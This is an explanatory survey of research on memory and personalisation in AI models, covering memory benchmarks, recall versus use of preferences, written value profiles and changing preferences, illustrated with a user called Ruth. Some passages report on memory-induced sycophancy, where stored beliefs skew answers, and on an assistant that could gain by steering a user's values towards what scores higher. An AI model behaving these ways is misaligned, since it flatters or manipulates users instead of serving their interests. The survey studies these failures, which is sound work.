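Suppose Ruth asks for a training camp abroad in April, and her query has the vector (0.96, 0.28). The entry about her marathon has the vector (1, 0) and the one about her father's illness has (0, 1), so their similarities to the query are 0.96 and 0.28. A system that keeps only entries above 0.6 will pass the marathon entry to the model and leave out the one about her father. His illness is the reason she might not go, but the entry about it is too far in meaning from a training camp to be kept.

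### ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini

All three products carry information from one conversation to the next. According to Pulipaka and colleagues, ChatGPT extracts memories at each turn and Claude does so at the end of a session. System prompts extracted from the products suggest that they usually add a fixed set of memories at the start of each conversation, rather than choosing ones that suit the question. That evidence dates from 2025, and the designs may have changed since.

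When a fixed set of memories is included in every prompt, the memory about Ruth's father is there when she asks about the training camp, and also when she asks about a spreadsheet. This design avoids the retrieval failure above because it leaves the model to decide which memories are relevant.

OpenAI introduced ChatGPT's memory in 2024, along with user controls. According to *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), Google's 2026 documentation for the business version of Gemini covers user profiles, saved memories, connected data sources and administrator settings.

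A person can also ask the assistant what it knows about them. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants ran a prompt in their own ChatGPT accounts that requested a profile based on their history and saved memories, with guesses marked as inferred. They could then edit the profile for the study. Because the assistant generates such a profile as new text, it can include guesses that are in no saved entry and omit entries that affect later replies. Correcting the profile also doesn't change the saved entries. To change what the assistant uses, Ruth needs access to the entries themselves.

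### Implied preferences

Most memory tests use conversations written by language models, in which simulated users tend to state their preferences plainly. Xiao and colleagues selected 2,500 dialogues of 6 to 249 turns from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. DeepSeek-V3.2 proposed memories for each dialogue, and human annotators checked them. The researchers then tested how well models extract memories, update them after a new conversation, find the relevant one among distractors, and use them in a reply.

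Models did not reliably extract traits that users had only implied. Even the strongest models could update only up to a limit, and retrieval became much less accurate as the number of distractors grew. Adding an explicit memory system improved recall but did not reliably make replies fit the user's preferences better.

The first result may overstate how well the models did. If DeepSeek missed a hint and the annotators only checked what it had found, the hint is also missing from the answer key, so no model loses points for overlooking it.

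One part of the test checks whether an assistant mistakes fiction for facts about the user. For example, an assistant shouldn't put the education of a character the user role-played in the user's CV. Similarly, if Ruth once asked for help with a short story narrated by a surgeon, an extraction step that ignores context could save "works as a surgeon" about her.

### Changes of mind and deletion

The update task in *AlpsBench* covers keeping, adding and modifying entries, but not deleting them. Memora, the benchmark in *From Recall to Forgetting* (Uddin, Shubham and colleagues, 2026), includes deletion. It simulates ten people whose preferences, activities and goals change over a week, a month or a quarter. The quarterly histories average 1,171 changes to memory per person, of which 19 per cent are deletions and 18 per cent are updates.

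The questions come in three kinds. Remembering questions require recalling stored information, such as a to-do list. Reasoning questions require combining entries, for example to work out how much of a grocery budget is left. Recommending questions test whether suggestions match a user's current tastes, for example after the user has grown bored of Christopher Nolan's films.

Ordinary scoring checks only whether the right information appears in the reply. The researchers also penalise information that should be gone:

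FAMA = max(0, MPA − λ(1 − FAA)), with λ = N_forget / (N_presence + N_forget).

MPA is the share of required facts that the reply includes, and FAA is the share of outdated facts that it leaves out. N_presence and N_forget are the numbers of required and outdated facts. Suppose Ruth has pulled out of the marathon and asks for a summary of her plans. The reply should include four current facts and leave out two outdated ones. If it includes three of the four but still mentions the race, which is one of the two outdated facts, MPA is 0.75, FAA is 0.5 and λ is 1/3, so the score is 0.75 − 0.17 = 0.58.

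The penalty for including outdated facts is mild. A reply with all four current facts and both outdated ones would still score 0.67, even though a plan that assumes she is running the race could be useless to her.

The table gives the best score of any system, out of 100.

| Task | One week | One month | One quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remembering | 71.8 | 44.1 | 40.8 |
| Recommending | 68.9 | 60.9 | 53.4 |
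| Reasoning | 30.0 | 14.0 | 11.0 |

Uddin and colleagues tested four language models, which read as much of the conversation history as fitted in their context windows, and six memory systems. The memory systems did best at remembering and reasoning, although all six wrote their answers with GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. A stronger model might well raise their reasoning scores. The histories are also unusually dense, with about 22 conversations a day.

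The memory systems relied more on outdated entries as histories grew. The penalty for outdated information lowered their combined score on the three tasks, out of 300, by an average of 18.2 points with a week of history and 29.5 with a quarter. The penalty shrank for language models used alone, but only because the older conversations no longer fitted in the context window.

The researchers also read 75 wrong answers from the best memory system for each task. Of the 25 bad recommendations, 16 used a preference that the user had since changed. On the other two tasks, the systems failed mostly because they retrieved only some of the entries they needed. One project summary included the objectives and deadlines but omitted the collaborators, whom the user had added later.

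### Recalling a preference and acting on it

An assistant can give a bad reply because it lost the information or because it had the information and didn't use it, and you can't tell which from the reply alone. Feng, Ma and Chersoni separated the two causes by testing each preference twice. They used 50 simulated people, each with 20 preferences, from an existing dataset to test 16 systems: four language models that read the whole history, four simple retrieval systems and eight more elaborate memory systems. All twelve retrieval and memory systems used GPT-4o-mini to write replies.

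One of the 1,000 preferences is a pollen allergy. The system learns about it in one of three ways:

- **Explicit:** the user says that they get hay fever every spring.
- **Incidental:** the user wants help with an email, which happens to mention sneezing and suggests meeting at a tea house instead of the park.
- **Inferential:** the user describes watery eyes on windy days among the blossoms and asks for tablets that won't make them sleepy, but never mentions an allergy.

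The system also receives about 79 other conversation snippets from the same user, including those containing the other 19 preferences. In the Know test, the user asks, "Do I have any seasonal allergies?" In the Act test, in a separate session, the user asks for a location and a packing list for a spring picnic. GPT-5 compares the reply with one from the same model without memory, and the system passes if its reply takes better account of the allergy.

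The utilisation rate is the share of recalled preferences that the system also acts on:

U = (passed both tests) / (passed the Know test).

When preferences were stated explicitly, Mem0 recalled 977 of the 1,000 but failed to act on 273 of those, so its utilisation rate (U) was 704/977, or 72 per cent. The table gives percentages and averages the utilisation rate over the three levels.

| System | Recalled, explicit | Recalled, incidental | Recalled, inferential | Utilisation rate |
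|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, whole history | 84 | 9 | 11 | 16 |
| GPT-4o, whole history | 99 | 37 | 61 | 32 |
| GPT-4o-mini with Mem0 | 98 | 31 | 52 | 55 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash, whole history | 99.5 | 56 | 81 | 57 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, whole history | 99 | 49 | 80 | about 67 |

Mem0 more than tripled GPT-4o-mini's utilisation rate. The whole history is about 30,000 tokens and fits in GPT-4o-mini's context window, so lack of space can't explain the difference. A few relevant facts in plain words seem easier for a model to act on than the conversations they came from.

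A memory system doesn't always improve recall. Zep/Graphiti recalled 53 per cent of explicit preferences, far fewer than GPT-4o-mini recalled when given the whole history.

Incidental mentions were harder to recall than inferential ones. An inferential conversation is about the topic without naming it, while an incidental mention is a side remark in a request about something else. Ruth's father is likely to come up as a side remark, such as when she asks an assistant to shorten an email that says she'll be at the hospital until four.

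Preferences about health had the lowest average utilisation rate across systems. Feng, Ma and Chersoni describe this as a weakness of all systems, but the two strongest models, Claude and Gemini, did better on health preferences than on neutral ones. Claude acted on 71 per cent of the health preferences it recalled and 57 per cent of the neutral ones, such as enjoying quiet mornings with tea. Perhaps strong models give more weight to an allergy when planning a picnic than to a liking for tea when choosing a gift, because the allergy matters more.

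The Act test has two weaknesses. The judge looks for a difference between the replies with and without memory, so a system fails if the reply without memory already suited the user. This makes the gap look larger than it is. Some passes also seem to be luck, since Zep/Graphiti recalled 2.3 per cent of incidental preferences but passed 10.8 per cent of the corresponding Act tests.

### Why recalled preferences go unused

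Feng, Ma and Chersoni looked for the causes of the 722 cases where Mem0 passed the Know test but failed the Act test. In the allergy case, they first added the original conversation about the allergy to the prompt with the picnic request. If the reply now took the allergy into account, they classed the case as a retrieval failure, since Mem0 had evidently not found the right information for the picnic request. If the reply still ignored the allergy, they added a plain statement that the user has a pollen allergy. They classed the case as a comprehension failure if this worked and an application failure if it didn't.

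Comprehension accounted for 53 per cent of the cases, retrieval for 31 and application for 16. For explicit preferences, retrieval was the most common cause, at 49 per cent. The question "Do I have any seasonal allergies?" resembles an entry about hay fever, but a request for a picnic doesn't. Similarly, a request for a training camp doesn't resemble an entry about Ruth's father.

The comprehension figure probably includes some failures of judgement, because stating a fact plainly next to a request also hints that the fact is relevant. GPT-4o-mini might have understood from the earlier conversation that the user had an allergy but not considered it when planning a picnic. To distinguish failures of comprehension from failures of judgement, the researchers could have given the model the same conversation and asked it directly about allergies. If it answered correctly but still planned a picnic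 among the blossoms, poor comprehension would not explain the mistake.

### Memories used where they do not belong

Every Act test involves a preference that should affect the reply, so an assistant that brought up Ruth's marathon in every reply would do well on the test but be tiresome to use.

Pulipaka and colleagues also tested memory-induced sycophancy, in which a stored belief skews an answer that should be objective. Suppose Ruth's assistant has stored "believes rest days are for people who lack discipline", and she asks how many rest days runners need. The assistant should give her the same answer as anyone else with her training load. Across 200 such questions, the median failure rate of the 18 models was about 98 per cent, and the best model, GPT-5.2, failed on 59 per cent. Like the earlier figures, these rates overstate everyday failures, and a question counted as failed if any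 of three replies was bad. Failures became much less common when the researchers removed the memories, so the memories contributed to the failures.

Stricter retrieval reduces misuse of memories but can also make assistants fail to use memories they need. Without a similarity threshold, irrelevant memories distorted answers to 50 per cent of the questions designed to test for this, on average. A threshold of 0.6 reduced this to zero and cut sycophancy from 88 to 14 per cent, but raised failures to use a needed memory from 20 to 97 per cent. As the training camp example suggests, similarity of meaning is a poor guide to relevance. Having a language model choose the memories reduced distortion from 50 to 31 per cent and raised failures to use a needed memory from 19 to 27 per cent, but barely affected sycophancy.

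The trade-off isn't inevitable for irrelevant memories. Claude Opus 4.5 failed to use a needed memory in only 2 per cent of cases and misused irrelevant ones on 18 per cent of the questions, well below the median. But its sycophancy failure rate was 87.5 per cent, so a model that usually ignores irrelevant memories can still defer too much to relevant ones.

Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, gave models a request paired with a stored preference and asked them to decide explicitly whether the preference should be ignored, support a more general answer, or dominate the answer. For example, somebody who likes music with a strong rhythm asks for audio to help them sleep. The table gives the percentage of correct decisions.

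| | Should ignore | Should support | Should dominate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 86 | 100 | 98 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6 | 84 | 24 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38 | 78 | 82 |
| GPT-4.1 | 28 | 34 | 96 |
| GPT-5 | 12 | 58 | 82 |

The models were far worse than people at recognising irrelevant preferences. With several preferences at once, people judged all of them correctly in 73 per cent of cases and the models in 2 to 6 per cent. The results from four models don't establish the researchers' claim that more capable models are worse at ignoring irrelevant preferences. GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4.1, but the smallest model did worst of all.

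Their remedy, RP-Reasoner, considers how the person would have phrased the request. It estimates

P(i | q, m) ∝ P(q | i, m) · P(i | m),

where i is a possible intention, q is the request and m is the memories. A language model imagines the request that the person would have written for each intention and ranks the intentions by how closely this matches the real request. It also ranks them by how plausible they are given the memories alone, and the method picks the intention with the best combined rank.

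Suppose Ruth likes fast music for running and asks for something to fall asleep to. If she had wanted fast music, she would probably have asked for a running playlist, so ignoring her preference ranks first based on the phrasing of her request. Using the preference ranks third on phrasing but first on her history. If ignoring it ranks second on history, its ranks add up to 3, compared with 4 for using it. The assistant chooses the option with the lowest total, so it plays quiet music.

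On failures collected from a commercial assistant, the model handled every preference correctly in 48 per cent of replies with ordinary prompting and 73 per cent with RP-Reasoner. Simply reminding the model to judge whether each memory applied lowered the share to 13 per cent, perhaps because the reminder drew more attention to the memories.

### Profiles that are always in the prompt

Wang and colleagues compared two ways of supplying personal information to 13 models. One was a profile of ten attributes, such as age, profession, health and preferences, which was always in the prompt. The other was retrieval from past conversations, in which a router first decided whether the question needed any memories. They measured three harms:

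- **Irrelevant personalisation:** the reply brings personal details into a question that has nothing to do with them, such as a maths problem.
- **Preference narrowing:** the reply leaves out options that would have been useful to this person.
- **Sycophancy:** the reply sides with the user when it should correct them or stay neutral.

The table shows the published scores, averaged over the 13 models. Higher scores are better. The middle column is the percentage of useful options that the replies included.

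| Information in the prompt | Avoiding irrelevant details | Useful options included | Resisting sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 81 | 87 |
| Profile | 51 | 43 | 31 |
| Retrieved memories | 95 | 55 | 67 |
| Both | 54 | 40 | 25 |

The profile did more damage than retrieved memories on all three measures, but its format may not be the reason, because the profile was in every prompt while the router could leave the memories out. The results do suggest that it is risky to put personal information in every prompt, as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini appeared to do in 2025.

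Models differed widely in how well they avoided irrelevant details. With a profile, GPT-5.4-mini scored 97 and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 12. When the researchers told models to consider first whether the personal information was necessary, Claude Haiku's score with both kinds of information rose from 16 to 91. The same instruction did little for narrowing. It raised the share of useful options that GPT-5.4-mini included from 39 to 45 per cent, compared with 86.5 per cent when the model had no information about the user. A model can remove a needless mention of Ruth's marathon from a draft, but it can't as easily detect that a useful suggestion is missing.

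People want some narrowing from personalisation. Ruth prefers short replies, so three good suggestions may serve her better than eight. But the omissions also varied with attributes such as gender and age, often along stereotypical lines, which is more worrying. If Ruth's age makes an assistant less likely to mention strength training, she will probably never find out.

### Whether people prefer replies that use their memories

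Most of the judges in these studies were language models, and most of the users were simulated. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, however, 87 people compared replies to their own past ChatGPT queries. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 5 wrote two replies to each query, one with nine retrieved memories of that person and one with none. The prompt for the first reply included one of three instructions: to use memories only if they would meaningfully improve the answer, to use them where relevant, or to look for ways to use them at every opportunity.

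| Judgement | Cautious prompt | Ordinary prompt | Aggressive prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred the reply with memory | 43.3% | 38.7% | 34.6% |
| Preferred the reply without | 40.6% | 41.9% | 49.3% |
| About the same | 16.1% | 19.4% | 16.2% |

People liked the replies less as the prompt pushed personalisation harder. The 2.7-point lead under the cautious prompt is too small to mean much, because the 821 judgements were spread over three prompts. The results also depended on the model. Under the ordinary prompt, people preferred Claude's replies with memory by 48 to 37 per cent, but preferred Gemini's without memory by 60 to 31 per cent.

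The researchers kept only the 15 queries from each person for which memory changed the reply most, so these figures don't describe typical daily use. People would presumably have no preference on the many questions where memory makes no difference.

Even an accurate and apparently relevant memory can make a reply worse. One participant asked when to work on a presentation due the next day. The reply with memory scheduled the work for noon, based on a stored memory that the participant was most productive then. The reply without memory suggested two blocks of work, a final run-through and a buffer the next morning. The participant thought the second reply was much better but didn't say why. Its plan was more thorough, and being productive at noon is a minor consideration the day before a deadline.

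Automatic judges chose replies with memory more often than people did. On the 291 pairs where people had a strong preference, they chose the reply with memory 45 per cent of the time. GPT-5.2, judging with access to the memories, chose it 67 per cent of the time, and an existing reward model 81 per cent. Training an assistant on such scores would teach it to mention people's lives more often than they like.

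### What the learned rubric does

The researchers then trained a reward model to predict people's choices. A language model read labelled examples and proposed criteria that might explain them, which the researchers merged into a rubric. In the version they describe, it has twelve features. Each compares the two replies or describes the situation, and a logistic regression learns the weights:

P(the person prefers the reply with memory) = σ(b + w₁x₁ + … + w₁₂x₁₂).

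The five largest weights, for features rescaled to the same spread, were:

| Feature | Weight |
|---|---|
| The reply with memory has more headings | +0.646 |
| It is longer | +0.571 |
| The retrieved memories are relevant to the query | +0.386 |
| Its assumptions about the person are justified by the memories | +0.323 |
| It assumes more about the person than the query establishes | −0.201 |

Suppose Ruth asks about a spreadsheet and the reply with memory mentions her dying father. Relevance and justification are each one standard deviation below average, and unwarranted assumptions are one above. With all other features at zero, the weighted sum is −0.91, and the predicted probability that she prefers this reply is 0.29. Adding two standard deviations more headings raises the sum to 0.38 and the probability to 0.59. This again shows a weakness of weighted sums, since enough formatting can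 offset an intrusive remark.

The rubric predicts which of two finished replies a person will prefer, so an assistant could write two replies and send the predicted favorite. It doesn't determine when to use a memory during writing, and only one of the five features above, the relevance of the memories, can be scored before a reply exists. The researchers haven't yet used the rubric to train an assistant.

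The full rubric predicted 72.8 per cent of strong preferences among people who were not in the training data, compared with 55 per cent for always choosing the reply without memory. The memory features alone predicted 62.5 per cent and the other features alone 67.0 per cent, so appropriate use of memory matters to people, beyond length and layout. There isn't much room for improvement, because when participants repeated some comparisons three days later, they chose the same side in 73.9 per cent of the cases where they had first expressed a strong preference.

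### Storage, interpretation or judgement

An assistant can fail to store what Ruth said, misinterpret what it stored, or misjudge whether it matters to her request. Combining the results for Mem0 in *Know It, Act on It* gives a rough idea of how common each failure is. Each column covers the same 1,000 preferences.

| Outcome with Mem0 | Explicit | Incidental | Inferential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not recalled when asked | 23 | 691 | 477 |
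| Recalled, but not retrieved for the task | 133 | 19 | 70 |
| Not understood from the conversation | 95 | 117 | 171 |
| Stated plainly, but not applied | 45 | 32 | 40 |
| Recalled and acted on | 704 | 141 | 242 |

For preferences that people only imply, the largest loss comes before the assistant acts. Mem0 may have saved an entry and failed to retrieve it, or saved a remark without inferring the preference it implied, so not all of the loss is strictly a storage failure. But better judgement about training camps won't help an assistant that can't answer a direct question about Ruth's father.

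By contrast, Mem0 recalled nearly all the preferences that people stated plainly, and GPT-4o-mini seldom failed to apply a plainly worded preference when it was in the prompt. Judgement looks like a small problem in this table only because every preference in it was supposed to be used. In the test by Feng, Gan and colleagues, which also put the preference in the prompt, GPT-4.1 was right 96 per cent of the time when the preference should dominate the answer and 28 per cent of the time when it should be ignored. The largest failure with information that reaches the prompt is therefore that models use it too readily.

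The two failures also affect Ruth differently. If the assistant never stored that her father is ill, she gets the reply a stranger would get and can mention him again. If it stored the fact but brings him up at the wrong moment, or lets one of her opinions distort its advice on injuries, its reply can be worse than the one a stranger would get.

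## Written accounts of a person's values that the person can correct

A value profile is a short written description of what a person cares about, which a system uses to predict or guide responses to that person. Software can infer one from choices, as it does reward weights, and save it as text, as it does memories. Language models can act on the profile without further training. Ruth can cross out a sentence that is wrong, but she can't correct a list of reward weights because she can't read it. She can read a memory entry such as "visits her father on Sundays", but it records only a fact, and the model has to infer why that fact matters.

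That is only worth the trouble if values tell a system something that a good record of preferences doesn't.

### The argument against preferences

Most widely used AI systems rest on the assumption that following people's preferences means following their values, according to IEAI (2026), an AI ethics institute at the Technical University of Munich. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that this assumption is mistaken. A preference only ranks two options. People construct that ranking from reasons and values, often at the moment of choosing, so a system that stores only the ranking can't determine how it applies to a new choice.

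Suppose Ruth turns down a training camp abroad. If she did so because her father is ill, she will probably turn down a work trip too, and might accept the camp if he recovered. If she did so because the camp was too expensive, neither prediction follows.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' other main objection is to putting all of a person's values on one scale. A utility function gives every option a number, so any two options are either ranked or tied. They argue that people also have preferential gaps, where they prefer neither option but don't consider them equal. Their example is a choice between a democratic country with a severe risk of poverty and a materially secure country without political freedoms. One sign of a gap is that a small improvement to one option doesn't settle the choice. If Ruth is torn between moving home for her father's last months and keeping a job she loves, a raise of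 £100 a year won't decide it, though it would if the options were tied.

They propose modelling a decision in three stages. First, each value evaluates the options separately. Then a context-dependent procedure combines these evaluations into a ranking, which may be incomplete. Finally, the person acts on the ranking. One way to combine values is a lexicographic order, in which the most important value decides and the others only break ties. This would fix the earlier problem with weighted sums, where enough brevity could outweigh helping Ruth be with her father. But using this order everywhere would be absurd, because the tiniest benefit to her father would outweigh everything else in her life. The rule for combining values must therefore specify when it applies.

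Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a single score is good enough in narrow settings such as buying groceries or planning travel, where people are willing to trade one value for another. Reward weights are probably adequate for setting the length of Ruth's replies.

### The best defence of preferences

Deferring to people's preferences avoids telling them what is good for them. Thoma (2020) credits orthodox welfare economics, which derives preferences from observed choices, with humility about other people's interests. The philosopher Richard Arneson, quoted by Voorhoeve, describes the good on this view as "an empty basket" that each person fills. An assistant that decided Ruth was a family person and argued with her about every long run would be hard to tolerate, and a record of only her choices doesn't encourage an assistant to behave that way.

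Voorhoeve's objection is that people can change their preferences and care about which ones they have. Ruth might wish she cared less about her finishing time, and giving her more help with it would ignore that wish.

Daniel Hausman and Michael McPherson offer a more modest defence. They argue that even if a good life doesn't consist in getting what one prefers, preferences are good evidence of what is good for a person, provided the person is pursuing their own interests and judges them well. Sarch (2015) replies that someone still has to show that this evidence is reliable enough, or at least the best available. Ruth's choices about her father also don't meet the first condition, because she isn't making them for her own benefit.

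*A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* argues for the stronger view that welfare consists in satisfying informed preferences. This view deals with choices people make by mistake. But *Full-Stack Alignment* points out that every method of cleaning up preferences, such as excluding choices made under addiction, relies on judgements about human flourishing that the preferences don't supply.

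The evidential defence seems the strongest, and it is compatible with writing values down. Ruth's choices are evidence, and the profile is a claim about what explains them. Because she can overrule that claim, the argument from humility supports a profile she can edit and counts against one she can't see.

### Profiles inferred from past judgements

Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, tested how well such descriptions predict people's judgements. Their method has three steps:

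1. Collect some of a person's past ratings, such as which comments they found toxic.
2. Have a language model, the encoder, write a profile that explains the ratings, with phrases such as "High tolerance for offensive language". The best encoder was Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro.
3. Give the profile and a new item to a smaller model, the decoder, which outputs a probability for each possible rating.

The researchers trained only the decoder. Training both models together could have produced a private code that allowed accurate predictions but meant something different to a human reader.

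To measure what the profile keeps, they compared the decoder's average loss, −log p(actual rating), under different conditions:

usable information = loss with no information about the person − loss with the profile.

Suppose the loss is 1.00 with no information, 0.85 with the profile and 0.80 with all the raw examples that the encoder used to write the profile. The profile lowers the loss by 0.15 and the examples lower it by 0.20, so the profile keeps 75 per cent of the examples' predictive information.

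On the four large datasets, which covered opinion surveys, hate speech, toxicity and moral judgements, profiles kept more than 70 per cent of the information that one decoder could learn from a few ratings. Raw examples always predicted best. Profiles predicted ratings better than demographic information did, except in the opinion survey, where political affiliation was a strong predictor. Each "rater" in the moral dataset was a single value, right or duty, which is much easier to describe in a sentence than a person like Ruth. What one decoder can learn from a few ratings may also be a small part of what matters to somebody.

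A person can correct a profile only if its wording affects the predictions in the way a reader would expect. Sorensen and colleagues tested this by showing Gemini two profiles and two sets of predictions for the same question. For a question about whether it is moral to refuse a vaccine, one profile stressed the collective good and the other individual liberty. Gemini matched profiles to predictions correctly in 80 to 96 per cent of cases, depending on the dataset, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The test used the profiles whose predictions differed most, so small edits may have less predictable effects. The researchers suggest letting people edit their profiles but didn't test this.

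Another experiment replaced each person's profile with the best fit from a small shared set. For toxicity ratings and political opinions, eight shared profiles predicted about as well as individual ones, so the individual profiles apparently captured little more than which group a person belonged to. For hate speech and moral judgements, the shared profiles fell further short of the individual ones.

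Several values can explain the same ratings, which is the problem Armstrong and Mindermann described for choices. Sorensen and colleagues warn that the encoder may pick one of these values arbitrarily. Putting the guess in words lets Ruth object to it, although it doesn't make the guess better supported.

### SynthesizeMe: testing explanations against choices

Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025), in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, try to filter out bad guesses before they reach the description. They start from pairs of replies and the user's choices:

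1. A language model guesses which reply the user chose and explains why. The software keeps explanations that led to a correct guess. It does this for ten random subsets of the choices and selects the set of explanations that best predicts other choices it has held back.
2. The model writes a persona, a short description of the user, from those explanations.
3. With the persona as context, the software selects the past choices that are most useful for predicting the held-back ones.

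The persona and the selected choices then go into the prompt of a language model that judges new pairs of replies. The filter is imperfect because a random guess between two replies is right half the time, even if the explanation is nonsense.

They tested the method on 131 users of Chatbot Arena (now LMArena) and 723 from PRISM. They kept only pairs on which automatic judges disagreed. The table gives the percentage of choices that Llama 3.3 70B predicted correctly.

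| Information about the user | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.7 | 54.4 |
| List of remembered facts | 57.6 | 54.2 |
| Persona | 53.7 | 53.8 |
| Selected choices | 62.0 | 57.8 |
| Persona and selected choices | 62.0 | 57.0 |
| None, but with the model fine-tuned on many users' choices | 71.5 | 63.5 |
| Persona, with the fine-tuned model | 72.2 | 64.0 |

The selected choices account for the whole improvement. The persona alone did slightly worse than no information, but the difference was within the margin of error. But with the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, a persona written with instructions tuned on the larger model raised accuracy on Chatbot Arena from 53.7 to 59.2 per cent. A shared model fine-tuned on other people's choices beat all the prompts, and adding personas to it made no reliable difference.

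A written account is much easier to move between models than a saved activation vector. Prompts that Ryan and colleagues produced with one model usually worked in another, and even those from a model with three billion parameters improved GPT-4o-mini's predictions.

PRISM's participants had also written a sentence or two about what they wanted from a chatbot, so the researchers could check the personas against these statements. GPT-4o-mini judged that 56.1 per cent of the personas written by the largest model strongly matched their own user's statement. When personas and statements were paired at random, 46 to 47 per cent still matched strongly, so much of what the personas contain would fit other users too. Most of the themes the researchers found in the Chatbot Arena personas concern how a reply is written or organised, such as "Analytical Depth" and "Clear and Concise". Only eight personas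 came under social and environmental concerns.

### Value cards drawn out by interview

Another way to find out what Ruth values is to ask her, but the obvious answer, "family", gives an assistant little guidance on what to do. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) therefore ask people what they pay attention to when they make a choice that matters to them.

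In this account, values are criteria people use in choosing that are not merely instrumental. When you pick a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend, you check that it is open and quiet enough for an intimate conversation. Only the second criterion reflects something you care about for its own sake.

In their study, GPT-4 interviewed people about how a chatbot should answer one of three difficult questions, including one from a Christian girl considering an abortion. If somebody gave a slogan or a rule, the interviewer asked what good the rule protects, or for a time when the person had lived by it. It then drafted a value card with a title, a summary and a list of things to attend to, which the person could edit. A card for Ruth might read:

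*Being there* means paying attention to times when he wants company more than help, plans that would put me out of reach, and chances to do something ordinary together.

An assistant could use this to identify a camp abroad as a problem, but not a run near the hospital. The same approach splits "honesty" into several cards, since it means admitting the limits of the evidence for one person and speaking from the heart when that feels risky for another.

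The cards also need an order. In a given context, one value is wiser than another if someone who has learned to choose by the first no longer needs the second, because the first clarifies what was important about the second or balances it with other concerns. Suppose Ruth has lived by "finish what I start" and later adopts "keep promises to the people who depend on me". When training clashes with a hospital visit, the new value is wiser for her if it covers everything that mattered to her about the old one.

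To collect such judgements, GPT-4 wrote stories about fictional people moving from one value to another, and participants voted on whether the person had become wiser. The votes form a moral graph, in which an arrow runs from one value to another if a majority judged the second wiser in that context. PageRank, an algorithm originally designed to rank web pages, then finds the values on which the arrows converge. If people judge A wiser than B and D wiser than A, the first judgement also counts in D's favour.

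The participants were 500 Americans, representative by age, sex and politics, who took a median of 15 minutes. Of these, 97 per cent finished with a card and 89.1 per cent felt well represented. Their graph had 85 values, 100 links and only one small cycle. On the abortion question, "Informed Autonomy" was the value that women with relevant experience mentioned most often. It rose towards the top as more votes came in, although nobody had given those women extra weight.

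The lack of conflict is less impressive than it looks, because Klingefjord and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to make each change sound like a gain in wisdom. They acknowledge that a convincing story may sway people. One control would be to write an equally persuasive story for the opposite change. If people also accepted that story, their votes would be measuring how persuasive the stories are.

The graph is meant to guide one model for everyone, but a majority's view of what is wiser shouldn't decide Ruth's priorities. She could answer the same comparisons for herself. *Full-Stack Alignment* extends this work and argues that neither preferences nor plain statements of values are adequate. It calls for "thick models of value" that have more structure than either.

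### What text loses compared with the history or a vector

Tan, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Textual Profiles and Latent User Embeddings for Personalization*, train a model to write profiles that are useful to a recommender system. Nobody has a correct profile to copy, so their method, BLUE, rewards the writer for useful results. The model writes several profiles from a shopper's history, and each earns

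R = R_text + R_emb.

R_text is 1 if a language model that reads the profile picks the shopper's next purchase from a list, and 0 otherwise. R_emb is higher when the profile's embedding is closer to that purchase than to other items, and when the purchase is closer to this shopper than to other shoppers.

The table shows the percentage of cases in which the system ranked the right item in its top ten out of 100. Random guessing would score 10%. The researchers trained the profile writer only on clothing, so the other columns show whether it also works for other kinds of items.

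| What the system used | Clothing | Books | Google reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history, fixed embedding model | 17.5 | 25.6 | 24.2 |
| Profile, fixed embedding model | 26.6 | 46.6 | 36.7 |
| Profile and last ten items, fixed embedding model | 30.6 | 51.6 | 43.6 |
| Learned sequence model (SASRec), trained on clothing | 52.6 | 37.1 | 34.0 |
| Profile and last ten items, embedding model trained on clothing | 40.6 | 50.0 | 48.4 |

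A profile can't contain more information about the shopper than the history it summarises, but it does better here because the fixed embedding model makes poor use of a long list of purchases. The learned vectors of SASRec, a standard recommender, were far better on clothing but worse elsewhere, presumably because they encoded patterns specific to clothes. When the researchers trained every system separately on each kind of product, the best sequence model found the right item 57.9 per cent of the time on average, compared with 52.4 per cent for BLUE.

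The profiles also left out some information completely, evidently including how generously a person gives stars. When a language model predicted star ratings from a BLUE profile, it was off by 1.5 to 1.8 stars on average, compared with 0.8 to 1.1 when it used the whole history.

The data here are purchases and reviews, which are very different from values, but the pattern matches the other two experiments with inferred text. Sorensen and colleagues found that raw examples predicted better than profiles, and in SynthesizeMe the selected choices accounted for all of the improvement for the largest model. A system that writes a profile of Ruth should therefore keep the evidence as well. Ruth can read the profile to see what the system has inferred about her, and the evidence helps the model in cases the profile doesn't cover.

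### Values that change, and systems that change them

Even an accurate profile goes out of date. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) criticizes current fine-tuning methods for still treating people's preferences as static. The harder problem is that an assistant Ruth talks to every day may be helping to change her preferences.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) formalizes this problem by writing the reward as R_θ(s, a, s′), where action a takes the world from state s to s′ and θ stands for what the person values at the time. If the person's values change from θ to θ′, the same event can receive a different score.

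Suppose Ruth would now rate an evening with her father 8 and a training session 3. After months of reading stories about running that her assistant chose, she might rate them 3 and 9. An assistant that maximises her score at the time gains by changing her, because her top score rises from 8 to 9. One that always uses her original scores doesn't gain from this, but it would also resist a change that she had thought through and chosen. The paper compares eight such definitions of alignment and finds that each either can allow undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical.

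One reply is to aim for what Ruth would want if she were better informed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think this works when people's preferences change because they learn something. It doesn't help when people deliberately take up a new way of life, or come to want less because their circumstances are bad, since neither their old preferences nor their new ones are then better informed.

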